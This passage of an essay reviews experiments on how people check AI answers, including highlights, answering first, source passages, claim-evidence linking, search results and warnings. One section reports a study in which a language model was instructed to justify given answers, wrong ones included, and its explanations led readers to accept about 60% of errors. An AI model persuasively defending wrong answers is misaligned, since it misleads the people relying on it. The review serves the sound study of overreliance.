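They also object to calling it overreliance whenever someone accepts a wrong answer. A person who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. That is a fair defence of the person's strategy, but measuring how many mistakes get through still requires the false positive rate.

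### What the reader already knows

People also need some idea of what a right answer would look like. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options, including surgeon and professor. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it.

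The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8,

where *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly between the five professions. The actual scores ran from 0.10 to 0.66, so about 92% of people agreed on the easiest biography and 47% on the hardest.

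Highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions about easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder. The maze studies found the opposite pattern, with highlights helping only in the largest mazes, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can still see that a line crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader has no firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

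The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI varied with difficulty, but this was only just significant (*p* = 0.039), and the corresponding result for accuracy was not significant (*p* = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also didn't analyse the cases where the AI was right. The highlights may simply have made people more sceptical about easy biographies, which would also have led them to reject some right answers.

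### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think about the question before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photos of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either give their own answer first, click a button to see the AI's answer, or wait 30 seconds for it.

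When the AI was wrong, these obstacles reduced the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

The obstacles helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but they also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time without obstacles and 57% with them. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, those figures imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

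These results combine all three obstacles, which didn't differ significantly, so they don't show that answering first is better than a short wait. The obstacles also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. On the full task with wrong suggestions, they raised accuracy from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest, a rise that could be due to chance.

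Committing to an answer first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. The medical students choosing drugs also answered first, and wrong advice still swayed those who had begun with the right drug. One possible reason such designs fall short, according to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), is that they still explain only the machine's recommendation, so someone who doubts it gets no help with the other options.

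Developers could also leave out part of the explanation. Fok and Weld predict that a line showing 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because finishing the path is much easier than solving the maze from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a line that stopped wherever it hit a wall. The 16 people who saw it followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no line, but not clearly fewer than people who saw a complete one.

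### Passages instead of explanations

A system can show the text an answer came from instead of explaining the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared the two approaches with 162 people, who judged AI answers to questions about three conservation articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, when the question was where a study of a threatened bird took place, the right answer was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

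One group could open the whole article, another saw three paragraphs found by a keyword search, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The acceptance rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy, the overall acceptance rate and the share of wrong answers.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
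| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

People who read explanations were the fastest, but they accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs. They also rejected far fewer right ones. Discrimination (*d′*), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, works out at roughly 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. The large differences in acceptance therefore come mostly from how willing people were to say "correct".

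The best choice therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how much its mistakes matter. At these acceptance rates, people would judge more answers correctly with the paragraphs than with the explanations only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would judge about 95% of answers correctly with explanations and 84% with paragraphs. But with explanations they would still miss six in ten of the AI's mistakes, a poor result for someone whose job is to find them.

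The experiment may exaggerate the harm of explanations. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer it was given. A model told to check the answer might give a more useful explanation.

#### Critiques, questions and debate

The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead of defending it as instructed. Irons and colleagues kept these explanations, so people might have accepted even more wrong answers if the model had always defended them.

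Developers could ask for such critiques on purpose, or have two models debate the answer. If Fok and Weld are right, either method should help most when it leads the reader to something they can check, such as the sentence that places the bird study in Scotland. Otherwise, the reader may see only two confident assertions, as people did when ChatGPT argued for two different ranks for the baseball manager Joe Torre.

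Letting people question the AI has had mixed results. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table used interactive explanations in multiple-choice tests. But in Kim and colleagues' smaller study, follow-up questions to ChatGPT rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A more detailed way to show the evidence is to link it to each claim. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the source papers, and marks any claims without support. In the study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used the new tool for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other.

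The tool lowered the researchers' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they didn't edit the model's drafts more heavily. On a scale where 1 means leaving the draft untouched, their edited versions averaged 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it. They also found the tool harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new tool in limited time left people with less attention for editing. Their measure could also miss useful changes, because it counts altered words rather than corrected mistakes. Someone who corrected the only wrong date in a draft would look almost completely reliant on the model. The study didn't report results for right and wrong claims separately, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was deserved.

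### Search results and warnings

Search results have worked better when people look at them. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of correct answers and answers with a subtle or obvious error. Some saw three Google results beside each answer, and others had to search for themselves. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an earlier experiment with 419 people, used similar answers to test a warning that the answers "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

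| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Right answers | Subtle errors | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

Seeing search results and searching for themselves both led people to rate wrong answers lower without rating right ones lower, which is better than making them more suspicious of every answer. The gap in ratings between right answers and subtle errors grew from 0.32 points with no search results to 0.62 when people saw them and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. About nine in ten search results contained a correct answer, so people might do worse on topics where good sources are hard to find.

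The warning had a smaller effect. It raised the share of subtle errors that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious errors from 48% to 57%. But it didn't stop people from liking or sharing wrong answers. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment contained errors, so the warning was more justified than it would be on a more accurate chatbot, where people might also learn to ignore it.

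Search results lowered people's overall rating of the AI from an average of 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. This gives companies an incentive to leave out a feature that helps customers notice mistakes, because it can make the product look worse.

### Do people use the tools they get?

Many of these results come from people who had little choice about checking. Nahar and colleagues required one group to search and upload a screenshot of what they found. Irons and colleagues replaced people who repeatedly failed to open the supporting text. In the PaperTrail study, people clicked on the evidence about 12 times per task with the new tool and 8 times with ordinary links, a difference that could be due to chance. Those averages exclude some people who rushed through without using the tools.

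When checking is optional, many people don't bother. In the earlier experiments with links and citations, people left most of them unchecked.

Running their own search lowered people's ratings of obvious errors by 0.38 points, but most of that benefit could disappear if few people choose to search. If only a quarter searched and the rest behaved like those with no search results, the average drop would be about 0.1 points. Results that appear automatically depend less on people's choice to search, and they lowered ratings of wrong answers about as much as people's own searches did.

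### Removing details the system can't support

The remedies above mostly help the reader judge an answer without changing it. A system can also remove details that it can't support or make them vaguer, as Goren and colleagues did.

Removing unsupported details could make detail a better sign of truth. In the earlier example, 98% of a model's right answers and 93% of its wrong ones included details. Suppose the removal reduced those shares to 90% and 40%. If 70% of the answers were right overall, a detailed answer would then have an 84% chance of being right, and one without details only 28%. Readers could reasonably trust detailed answers more, without checking anything.

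The system would have to be good at recognising support, though. In a test on scientific text, Martin-Boyle and colleagues' software found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one dataset and 62% of those that a language model had labelled in another. The software can't put a warning mark on a claim it misses, and readers may take the missing mark as a sign that the claim is sound.

Removing details also helps little if the main answer is wrong. Participants in the cockroach experiment accepted most wrong answers even without an explanation. A system that can't find support for its main answer needs to withhold or qualify that answer too.

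Finally, a supported detail can still mislead if it doesn't help show whether the answer is right. A system that checked every statement about the cockroach might delete the claim about its flight but keep the fact that Sputnik 10 was a Soviet spacecraft launched in March 1961. That fact could still make the answer "cockroach" more believable, much as the description of John Key at a podium made claims about him more believable.
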